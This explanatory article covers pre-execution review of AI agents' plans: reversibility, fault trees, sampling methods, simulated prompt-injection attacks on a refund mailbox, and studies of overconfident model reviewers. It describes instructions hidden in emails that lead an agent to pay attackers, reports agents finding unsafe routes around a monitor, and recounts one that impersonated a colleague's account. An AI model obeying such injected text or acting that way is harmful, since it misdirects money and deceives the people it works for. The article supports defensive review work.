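# Reviewing AI agents' plans before they act: failure-probability estimates and simulated attacks

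## What it means to review an agent's plan before it runs

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser, an email account or a payment system. An action is one tool call with its exact arguments, such as sending a named file to a named address. A plan is the sequence of actions the agent proposes before carrying them out. Pre-execution review is any check of a plan or an action before it changes anything outside the agent. For example, a reviewer can estimate how likely the plan is to end in a stated bad outcome. A reviewer can also simulate an attack by trying to make the plan go wrong in a sandbox, which is an isolated copy or imitation of the real environment.

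Agents need this sort of check more than chatbots do because their mistakes can do harm outside the conversation. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that an error that would only produce wrong text in a dialogue can become a deleted file, a leaked secret or an unintended transfer. The agent acts with somebody's real permissions. It also reads the user's request, harmless web text and an attacker's text through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in content that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection.

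### A mailbox full of refund requests

Suppose a company has overcharged some customers and asked them to write to a shared mailbox. An employee tells an agent to refund everyone the company overcharged. The agent reads the mailbox, lists the claimants, uses the billing records to calculate what the company owes each one, queues the payments and releases them.

Many things can go wrong without an attacker. The agent may send two refunds to a customer who wrote twice, or misplace a decimal point. But attackers can also reach the agent, because anyone can write to the mailbox. A stranger may pose as a customer and give a new account number. Another message may contain an instruction meant for the agent, not the staff, to add a payee to the list.

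Task failure and harm are different here. The task fails if a customer with a valid claim gets nothing. It succeeds if every valid claimant gets the right sum, even if a thief is also paid and the company loses money.

### Why irreversible actions matter most

When a mistake is easy to undo, a company can let the agent act and repair any damage later. Review before execution is most useful when mistakes are hard or impossible to undo. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the hazard as lopsided because one irreversible call can wipe out hours of correct work, which no amount of good reasoning afterwards can restore.

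*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for reversing an action exactly. The earlier state must have been recorded in full, the party on whose authority the agent acts must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A released refund meets the first condition, since the ledger shows the old balances, but fails the other two because the company cannot withdraw money from the recipient's account and the recipient may have already spent it. The company can ask for the money back, but that is compensation, and being able to take a compensating step does not prove that the remaining damage is small.

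Some designers build an undo into their tools. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system that coordinates several agents working on shared data, each tool saves whatever a reversal would need before it acts, such as a full dump before deleting a database, and keeps a script ready to restore the earlier state. *CoAgent* names external email and payments as operations for which no such script is possible. Restoring an earlier state can also do harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, putting back a saved copy erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime.

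Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. They put 333 in the lowest class, which covers tools that only read. Of the other 203, they put 115 in the highest class, which covers disclosure to outsiders and anything the classifier does not recognise. If these labels are roughly right, a reviewer can ignore most tools and concentrate on the rest. But the labels are drafts, and when Sufi re-rated a sample with AI suggestions, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the drafts and 67 were higher.

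Irreversibility is a reason to review an action more closely, but it is not evidence that the action is wrong. Kang and colleagues tested a gate that comes close to blocking everything irreversible. It searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed one, scores that sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step, and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. On simulated customer-service tasks, the gate improved average task reward in eight of eighteen combinations of model and domain. Reward rose for weaker models handling airline bookings and often fell for stronger models. Task reward does not measure prevented harm, so the gate may have prevented some harm even where reward fell. But if the gate's author marked payments as irreversible, it would block the refunds every time, whether the list was correct or forged.

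### Whole plans, single actions and finished runs

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and sorts them by when the check happens. Fifteen check before execution starts, eight check each action as it comes up, and six examine the run after it ends. The other nine have no definite time for the check.

A reviewer with the whole plan can see how the steps combine. For example, forty refunds may each fall below the company's limit but all go to the same account, which nobody would notice by checking one payment at a time. In *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) favour reviewing the plan before it runs because the agent has laid out everything it intends to do but hasn't started doing it.

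This kind of review needs a complete plan, and most of the tools in Dantas and colleagues' sample that check before execution need a finite workflow that someone has specified in advance. Many tasks do not begin with one. The refund agent cannot name a single payee until it has read the mail. A sensible compromise is to let it read and calculate, which has no outside effects, and to review the plan once every payee and amount is fixed but before anything enters the payment queue. By then the agent has also read any hostile messages in the mailbox, so the reviewer has to allow for the possibility that an attacker wrote part of the plan.

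Checking each action as it comes up works even when the plan changes partway through, but each check covers only one action. Dantas and colleagues cite one study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. The agents had found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the reviewers ask for a replication before anyone relies on it.

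Reviewing a finished run can't prevent failures in that run, but it can catch an agent that wrongly reports success, and it produces records that can be used to improve later estimates. A workflow can include reviews both before and after a run, and *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes one that does. Before executing a plan, the agent looks for ambiguities and asks the user about any that have consequences, such as whether "overcharged" includes customers who have already received a credit note. After executing a plan, it always reviews its results before reporting them.

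### The stages of a review

A full pre-execution review would have eight stages, drawn from different tools because most published tools cover only one or two. Dantas and colleagues divide the process more coarsely into writing down the safety requirement, checking the plan against it, and acting on a violation. Only one of the 38 studies they classified fit two of these categories, and none fit all three, although they had a strict rule for counting a study in more than one category.

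The first stage is to state the plan with exact arguments. Nobody can review "refund the overcharged customers". A reviewer can check "pay 41.20 euros to customer 1187, at the account on file, for double billing in March". *Prefix Executability* (2026) gives a checklist for plans in this form:

- every tool exists, and its required arguments are present and in the right format;
- every value comes from the request, the known starting state or an earlier step;
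- the agent collects information before it uses it;
- prerequisites, such as an authorisation, hold before the step that needs them;
- the planned changes are consistent with the current state and with one another.

These checks find broken plans. A plan that pays a thief can pass all five.

Next the reviewer states each bad outcome as a claim that will turn out true or false, such as "at least one payment reaches an account that does not belong to an overcharged customer" or "at least one valid claimant receives nothing". A claim like "something goes wrong" is too vague to have a probability. Third, the reviewer estimates the probability of each outcome, which can be done by calculating over the plan's steps, having a model read the plan, or using the record of earlier runs.

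The fourth stage is simulation. The reviewer runs the plan in a sandbox or uses a world model, which predicts the state an action would lead to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agent products include a dry-run mode, which shows users the predicted changes while they can still amend the plan. For the refunds, the output would be a list of payments and the resulting balances.

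The reviewer then attacks the simulation by planting forged claims and hidden instructions in a copy of the mailbox, running the agent on it and counting how often a fraudulent payment gets through. The resulting attack success rate applies only if an attack takes place. If planted messages succeed in 30% of trials and one real mailbox in a hundred contains such a message, attacks add about 0.3 percentage points to the failure probability, assuming that real attackers are about as skilled as the simulated ones. The reviewer uses the findings from this stage to update the earlier estimate.

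The sixth stage is the report. Huang and colleagues' guardrail model returns a verdict (harmless or risky), a risk category and a short explanation. Someone approving the refunds would also want to know which payment is in doubt and which message it came from.

The decision comes next, at an approval gate, where the action waits until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. The approver may let the plan through, refuse it, or send it back with a question. When the approver is a person, the quality of the decision depends partly on how many such requests they have already clicked through that day.

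The last stage is to execute only what the approver allowed. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found seventeen fixed security advisories for three agent products in which the approval either did not cover what the agent executed (twelve cases) or was still in effect after the facts it was based on had changed (five).

### Where the methods come from

Estimating failure probabilities step by step owes much to nuclear engineering, where engineers needed to find the chance of an accident that had never happened. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined risk by the likelihood of an event and its consequences. His team drew event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each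 safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the unwanted result and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. For the refunds, an event tree might start from a forged email and a fault tree from money in the wrong account.

The team combined the branches and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year across the hundred reactors then expected. They conceded that they could not prove they had considered every possible sequence of events.

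*The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian Thomas Wellock, describes how the study of the same name was received. An outside committee praised the study's methodology but called some of its calculations "indefensible" and objected to the soothing tone of its executive summary, which the Commission then disavowed. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. A list of the ways a plan can fail may therefore be worth having even when its probabilities are poor. The episode is also a warning against printing a single confident figure at the top of a report.

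Simulated attacks come from red teaming, a long-standing military exercise in which one group plays the enemy. Computer security adopted the practice and its name, and companies pay specialists to break into their systems before criminals do.

The third ancestor is a meeting technique. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) proposed that a team about to start a project should assume it has already failed and explain what went wrong, rather than discuss what might go wrong, as they would in an ordinary critique. Part of the purpose is to let people voice doubts they have kept to themselves. Collins, in *The premortem*, retells one of Klein's cases, in which a previously silent member of a military software team revealed that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. As evidence, Klein cites 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington,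 and reports that imagining an event had already occurred improved people's ability to identify the reasons for it by 30%. The second stage of a plan review requires finding such reasons, although the figure does not measure whether projects succeed.

### Measuring how good a reviewer is

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 refunds, of which ten are dangerous, a base rate of 1%. The reviewer flags eight of the ten, so its recall is 80% and its miss rate 20%. It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless refunds, a false-alarm rate of 10%. The approver now has 107 flags to examine, and only eight of them, about one in thirteen, point to a real danger. When the base rate is low, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

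Miss and false-alarm rates apply to yes-or-no verdicts. Probabilities need other measures, and five past refund runs are enough to show how these work:

| Run | Estimated risk | The same estimate, halved | Money went to a wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.35 | yes |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | no |
| C | 0.30 | 0.15 | yes |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10 | no |
| E | 0.10 | 0.05 | no |

Discrimination is the ability to rank bad plans above good ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad run has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen good one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains six pairs of one bad run and one good run. Run A outranks all three good runs, and run C outranks D and E but not B. Five of the six pairs are therefore ranked correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5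 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Halving every risk estimate does not change the ranking of the plans, so the AUROC stays the same. But someone who refuses any plan with a risk above 0.5 would have stopped run A under the original estimates and allowed it under the halved ones. The estimates should therefore also be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the plans given a 10% risk should fail. If a reviewer gives fifty plans a 10% risk and twenty of them fail, it is understating the risk fourfold. Calibration is not enough on its own either, because a reviewer that gives every plan the base rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish riskier plans from safer ones.

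The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between each run's estimate and its outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the bad outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The original estimates in the table score (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.158. Giving all five runs the base rate of 0.4 would score 0.24. The halved estimates also score 0.24 after rounding, so halving removes almost all of the advantage over using the base rate, even though it doesn't change the ranking.

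A low Brier score can mislead when bad outcomes are rare. A reviewer that assigned zero risk to all 1,000 refunds would score 0.01, which looks excellent, but would miss all ten dangerous payments. The score needs to be compared with the score from predicting the base rate for every refund.

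## Calculating the probability that a plan fails

The simplest way to calculate a plan's failure probability is to estimate the risk of each step and combine the estimates. Suppose a plan has n steps, and each has the same probability p of causing the stated bad outcome, however the other steps turn out. One step goes well with probability 1 − p, all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one causes the bad outcome with probability

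1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of a plan's five steps has a 1% chance of failing, the plan's chance of failing is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. Adding the five risks gives 5%, so a reviewer of a short plan with small risks can just add them. For fifty such steps, the sum is 50% but the formula gives 39.5%.

Small risks add up quickly in long plans. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that an agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a less than even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper on long tasks, uses the same arithmetic to calculate the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate. If each step succeeds with probability a, a task of ln s / ln a steps succeeds with probability s. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so cutting the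 error rate tenfold makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

The p in the formula must be the chance that a step causes the stated outcome, not the chance that the agent makes a mistake. An agent that misreads an email and corrects itself two steps later has done no damage, but it can't correct a payment released to the wrong account. The formula therefore fits irreversible steps better than it fits reading and calculating.

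Real agents follow the formula only loosely. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent may have a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The paper calls its evidence only suggestive, and later measurements are mixed. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. The formula therefore predicts 33.0% for tasks about four times as long, but the model completed 22.2%. The average across all ten models in the study was 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones, whereas a constant risk per step would make success rates keep falling as tasks get longer.

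One reason agents do worse than the formula predicts is that errors make later errors more likely. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that gap, since they cause both the first failure and the later ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model, not an established law. It suggests that runs tend either to go well or to derail completely.

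A more general formula allows the risk to change from step to step. Let h_t be the chance that the outcome occurs at step t, given that it has not occurred before. The chance of getting through n steps without the outcome is always (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_n). But the reviewer needs a separate risk for every step, and each risk depends on what happened earlier, so some methods fit Markov chains to records of past runs instead of guessing.

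### Shared causes and fault trees

Suppose the refund agent makes five payments, each with a 1% chance of going to a wrong account. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong payment is 4.9%. If the only possible cause is a corrupted customer file that would send all five payments to wrong accounts, the chance is 1%. The expected number of wrong payments is 0.05 in both cases. Without knowing how the errors are related, a reviewer can say only that the chance of at least one is between 1% and 5%.

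Shared causes of failure are a bigger problem when calculating how well safeguards work. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they always missed the same errors.

Fault trees show such dependencies. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) set out the method in *Fault Tree Handbook*, written for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works down through its causes to basic events whose probabilities can be estimated. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur to produce the event above it, and an OR gate joins causes that can each produce it alone.

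Here is a small tree, with invented percentages, for the refunds when nobody is attacking. One check compares each account number on the payment list with the customer file, and then an employee looks through the list with the same file open.

- Money reaches a wrong account (AND)
  - The payment list contains a wrong account number: 10% of runs
  - Both checks pass it (OR)
    - The customer file contains the same wrong number: 4%
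    - Both checks slip up separately (AND): 10% for each check

The 4% and 10% figures apply to runs that have a wrong number on the list. The chance that both checks miss the wrong number is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10 × 0.10, or just under 5%. Multiplying this by the 10% at the top of the tree gives a failure probability of about 0.5%.

Suppose a reviewer had tested each check on its own. Each would have missed 13.6% of wrong numbers, counting both the bad file and its own errors. Multiplying as if the checks were independent gives 0.10 × 0.136 × 0.136, or 0.18%, which understates the risk almost threefold. Fault-tree software avoids this mistake. *Common Cause Analysis*, a help page from the software vendor PTC, describes how it replaces each basic event with an OR gate whose inputs are the event's own cause and the shared cause.

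The company can also use the tree to decide where to focus its effort. Even if neither check ever failed on its own, the risk would fall only to 0.4%, because a single bad customer file would still defeat both. Confirming account numbers against a different source would remove this shared cause and lower the risk to 0.1%.

Wang and colleagues note that verifiers often work from the same information as the agent they check. They cite tests in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. A wrong account number would be an error of the second kind, since it looks like a right one. In their own study of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so these last two percentages are rough.

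An unfavorable estimate can put people off calculating probabilities. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), a calculation once gave a mission success probability so low that it discouraged the agency from quantitative risk analysis. NASA relied on qualitative methods until after the *Challenger* accident in 1986.

### What repeated runs can prove

A reviewer can also estimate the failure probability by running the whole job many times in a sandbox and counting the failures, instead of calculating it from the steps. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. When no runs fail, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. This bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

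After a hundred clean runs, the risk could still be 3%. If the company releases a batch of refunds every working day, a 3% risk means seven or eight bad batches a year. The reviewer needs about 3,000 clean runs to claim a risk below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to claim a risk below 0.01%.

The 95% describes how the method performs over many uses. If the true risk were above 3%, fewer than one in twenty sets of a hundred runs would finish without a failure. The 95% doesn't mean that this plan has a 95% chance of being safe.

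If six of 100 runs fail, the estimated risk of failure is 6%, but the exact binomial method gives a 95% interval from 2.2% to 12.6%. That interval is so wide that a reviewer who ran 100 runs of each plan and found six failures for one and nine for the other would have little reason to prefer the first.

More runs narrow the interval slowly. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, a draft chapter for a book on military planning, note that reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. Rare failures need especially many. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that estimating a probability of 0.001 to within a relative error of 1% takes about ten million runs.

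All these figures depend on the runs being independent. Once every payee and amount is fixed, repeating the payments a hundred times in the same sandbox will produce the same result each time, which is hardly more informative than one run. The reviewer has to vary whatever is uncertain, such as the wording of the messages, the state of the customer file and the agent's own random choices. A reviewer who runs the agent a hundred times on one mailbox learns how consistently it handles that mailbox, but little about how it will handle the next one. The reviewer also has to restart the count if someone changes the agent's instructions after a failure, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

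### Finding and weighing rare failures

Rare failures matter when people use agents on a large scale. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) observes that even a one-in-a-billion failure probability could produce many failures if a billion people ran agents continuously. Waiting for such failures to appear in ordinary simulation is impractical.

Importance sampling makes rare outcomes turn up more often, then corrects the estimate for their increased frequency. Kahn and Marshall (1953) presented it in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations* as one of several ways to get the same accuracy from fewer samples. Kahn and Mann later explained it with dice. Two fair dice total three in one throw out of eighteen. Suppose somebody loads both dice so that one and two each come up a third of the time instead of a sixth. A total of three is then four times as common,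 so the experimenter counts each such throw as a quarter of a success. The average is still 1/18, but the relative error is less than half as large for the same number of throws.

The same correction works for any simulation. For each failure, the reviewer divides the probability of that case in the real world by its probability in the biased simulation. The estimate is the sum of these ratios divided by the total number of runs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applies this to simulated traffic and uses early runs to choose a bias that produces more dangerous situations.

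For the refunds, suppose the agent sometimes confuses customers who share a name, and one mailbox in a hundred contains such a pair. The reviewer builds 1,000 test mailboxes and puts a pair in half of them. A failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, in a mailbox with a pair and 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, in a mailbox without one. If 50 of the mailboxes with a pair lead to a wrong payment and none of the others do, the estimated risk is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1%. An ordinary simulation of 1,000 mailboxes would have produced about one failure, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

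But the estimate is precise only for shared names. Even with no failures in 500 runs on the other mailboxes, the risk there could still be 0.6%, and a single failure in those runs would have roughly tripled the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* explains that if the biased simulation seldom produces some kinds of failure that matter in the real world, the weights become very large and the estimate can collapse. Kahn and Mann showed that there is always a bias that gives a perfect estimate, but finding it takes at least as much computation as solving the original problem. A simulation full of shared names is also a bad way to estimate how often valid claimants go unpaid because, as Kahn and Mann warned, samples chosen to estimate one quantity are usually poor for estimating others.

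*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer to a particular query. A second, less safe model generates the answers, and each answer is weighted to correct for how much more likely that model was to produce it than the model under test. Estimating the risk of a plan also requires probabilities for what the agent will find in the mailbox and how other systems will respond.

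Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft come too close. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, was used to choose the pilots' manoeuvres in a simulator. The program earned a reward for causing a near collision and a penalty for failing to, which was larger the further apart the aircraft stayed. At every step, its reward also included the logarithm of the manoeuvre's probability. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program favoured the most probable sequence of manoeuvres that led to a near collision.

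Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near collisions in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain random simulation found none. The 18% is not a failure probability, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble and the program was searching for near collisions. The likelihood given for each failure is useful only for ranking. When the search found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the program had missed it.

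In some of the failures, three aircraft met and the system gave all three the same instruction, so they closed in on one another without gaining any vertical separation. This happened because the system coordinated aircraft in pairs. The problem was rare, but the developers already knew about it and considered it important enough that they were fixing it.

To test an agent's plan, the program would choose the contents of the mailbox instead of pilots' manoeuvres, and the penalty could depend on how many checks stopped a wrong payment. An approver could then read a short account of the most likely way a loss would happen, including the actual messages. Lee and colleagues also ran two collision-avoidance systems side by side to find cases where only one failed, and a reviewer could do the same with a plan and its revision.

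### Adding attacks to ordinary risk

Both methods need to know how likely each disturbance is. That is reasonable for typing errors and shared names, but an attacker chooses the message most likely to work. A reviewer can still combine ordinary risk with attack tests by treating the attack as a separate event:

P(harm) = (1 − q)p0 + q p1

Here q is the chance that an attack takes place, p0 is the risk without one, and p1 is the attack success rate. The fault tree gives a p0 of 0.5%. If six of 100 simulated attacks on copies of the mailbox ended in a payment to the attacker, the estimated p1 is 6%.

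| Chance of an attack (q) | Ordinary part, (1 − q)p0 | Attack part, q p1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4995% | 0.006% | 0.51% |
| 1% | 0.495% | 0.06% | 0.56% |
| 10% | 0.45% | 0.6% | 1.05% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 3% | 3.25% |
| 100% | 0% | 6% | 6% |

Strictly, p1 should also include ordinary mistakes that happen during an attack. If these mistakes are independent of the attack, p1 is 1 − 0.94 × 0.995, or 6.5%. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty from testing only 100 copies. Given the interval of 2.2% to 12.6% for p1, the total at q = 50% could be from 1.4% to 6.6%, even if p0 and q are exactly right.

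The attack success rate also depends on what the attacker can do. Wang and colleagues make this point about published tests, citing a rate of 24% for GPT-4 in one setup on an early benchmark. In the example, a thief who can write to the mailbox once has a 6% chance of succeeding. If attempts are independent, a thief who can try ten times has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same formula as for a plan with ten steps. The reviewer therefore has to state how many attempts p1 covers.

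### Whether to report one number or two

The weakest part of this calculation is q, because attackers respond to what they can gain. Past frequency is a fair guide for something like file corruption, which doesn't become more common when it would be profitable. But if the company raises its refund limit from 50 euros to 5,000, or people learn that an agent reads the mailbox, an estimate based on past attacks will be too low. If the company relaxes its checks because q is low, attacks become more rewarding and q can rise.

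Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose a company has two equally busy mailboxes with attack success rates of 2% and 10%, for an average of 6%. If attackers target half of all runs and choose them at random, they add 3 percentage points to the risk. If they target only the weaker mailbox, they add 5 points, although q and the average success rate are the same.

For these reasons it makes sense to report p1 separately. A reviewer can measure p1 for a stated kind of attack, whereas q is often a guess about what unknown people will do. Multiplying p1 by a small q also hides important changes. At q = 0.1%, a rise in the attack success rate from 6% to 60% moves the total only from 0.51% to 0.56%. An approver who saw only the total would miss that the agent now obeyed most of the attackers who reached it.

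The reviewer can also assume the worst case. The total is linear in q, so its maximum is the greater of p0 and p1, here 6%. This suits a public mailbox, where anybody can attack by sending an email, and the reviewer doesn't have to guess what attackers intend.

Still, there is a reasonable case for one combined number. Without it, whoever decides whether to release the refunds has to combine the two separate numbers by instinct. Any consistent rule for that decision depends on an assumption about q anyway. With the figures above, an approver who tolerates a total risk of 1% should refuse the plan only if q is above about 9%. It's better to write that assumption down so that a colleague can dispute it.

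The worst-case rule can also waste money. Suppose the company can afford either a better customer file, which would cut p0 from 0.5% to 0.1%, or a better filter for hidden instructions, which would halve p1 from 6% to 3%. Under the worst-case rule, the company would always buy the filter. Under the combined formula, the file is the better purchase whenever q is below about 12%. For an agent that reads only internal records, where planting a message would take a dishonest employee, the worst-case rule would lead the company to buy the wrong one.

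On balance, the separate numbers should come first, because the combined figure can be calculated from them but they can't be recovered from it. A combined figure is a useful addition if it comes with the attack rate q it assumes, or better, with a range such as "0.5% to 3.3%, depending on whether attacks are rare or affect half of all runs". When strangers can reach the agent and the payments are large, the worst case is the safer default.

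### Errors that no formula removes

Every calculation so far covers only the outcomes that somebody listed. The refund tree, for example, omits the possibility that the agent emails the whole payment list, with names and account numbers, to one of the claimants. That would be a serious leak even if every payment were correct, but the 0.5% doesn't include it.

Agents can produce outcomes that nobody would have listed. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. A reviewer might have listed copying the wrong code or failing to start the server, but probably not renaming an account. The surrounding software can also behave unexpectedly. In 26 of 58 failed runs from one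 collection, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Existing lists of failure types had no category for this.

A reviewer can add a branch called "anything else" to the tree, but its probability has to come from experience with similar jobs, not from the tree. That probability should not be zero.

The other error is a model that differs from the world. Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the early alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic, so it made some sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they were. Errors that make a failure look less likely than it is are more dangerous. Formal proofs have the same problem. They show only that a plan obeys the rule as written, so a valid proof can be irrelevant if the problem was mistranslated. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models correctly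 translated between 24.8% and 34.2% of planning problems from ordinary language into a formal one.

More simulation does not reduce the risk that comes from differences between the sandbox and the real system. Suppose 3,000 clean runs put the risk in the sandbox below 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the imitation bank differs from the real one in a way that makes one run in five pay a wrong account. That possibility adds 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, to the risk, which is ten times the bound from the runs. Another 27,000 clean runs would lower the bound to 0.01% but would not change the 1%.

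## Models that read a plan and judge its risk

A fault tree takes time to draw and covers only the failures its author thought of. A language model can read a plan in seconds, without a tree, and estimate how likely it is to succeed or say whether it looks dangerous. This is cheap enough for a company to review every plan. But most tests of probability estimates measure task failure, while tests of verdicts such as "harmless" or "risky" usually measure harm, so good results on one kind of test are weak evidence of good results on the other.

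### Asking a model for the chance of success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models' stated probabilities of success on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems in which an agent must change a code repository so that its tests pass. The changes average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a reviewer built on the same model as the agent estimated the probability that each attempt would succeed. Agent and reviewer shared a model so that the estimates would depend on what the reviewer could see, not on whether it was more capable than the agent.

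Before the agent started, the reviewer saw the task description and could read the repository, but could not run code or change files. The reviewer then read the record of the agent's steps at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the work. After the agent finished, the reviewer read the patch, meaning the agent's changes to the code. A separate version of the reviewer that read the patch had instructions to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

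| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate from the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

All the averages are far too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. Someone who used these estimates to decide which attempts to trust would accept many failed attempts and reject few successful ones.

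The estimates made before the work were less accurate than predicting each model's actual success rate for every task. That constant prediction would produce a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The estimates scored worse, at 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34. The reviewers that read patches also did worse than the base rate, even when they looked for bugs.

Asking several models did not help much either. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. Their agreement was poor evidence because all three tended to overestimate the chance of success.

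The AUROC, which measures how well the estimates ranked the tasks, was 0.62 for GPT (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.64 for Claude (0.49 to 0.78) before the work. Gemini's was 0.53, which is close to chance. The reviewers did slightly worse after reading the patch, with 0.58 for GPT (0.46 to 0.70), 0.55 for Claude (0.42 to 0.67) and 0.51 for Gemini.

Surprisingly, the reviewer ranked tasks better when it had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence and leads it to give less weight to how hard the task is. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the reviewer estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would need the exact name of an internal setting and had no outside reference for it. The reviewer that read the patch judged that the logic seemed sound and estimated 82%,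 but the patch failed.

The differences between the two reviewers are not statistically significant, although they go in the same direction for all three models. If the effect is real, an easy precaution would be to have the reviewer judge how hard the task is before it sees the agent's plan. But the intervals are so wide that these reviewers may have ranked the tasks barely better than chance.

As the reviewers watched the agent work, they became less confident but not much better at telling which attempts would succeed. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. Estimates fell by similar amounts for attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, and the averages for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other. A company that stopped a run whenever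 the estimate dropped would have stopped many runs that were going to succeed.

There is little evidence that using a different model as the reviewer solves this problem. On 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini gave GPT's patches a higher average chance of success than Gemini's, by 23 points when GPT was the reviewer and 19 points when Gemini was. Some of this difference may be justified, since GPT solved more of the full set of tasks. The estimates were too high for every pairing of reviewer and patch author.

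### Telling the reviewer to look for faults

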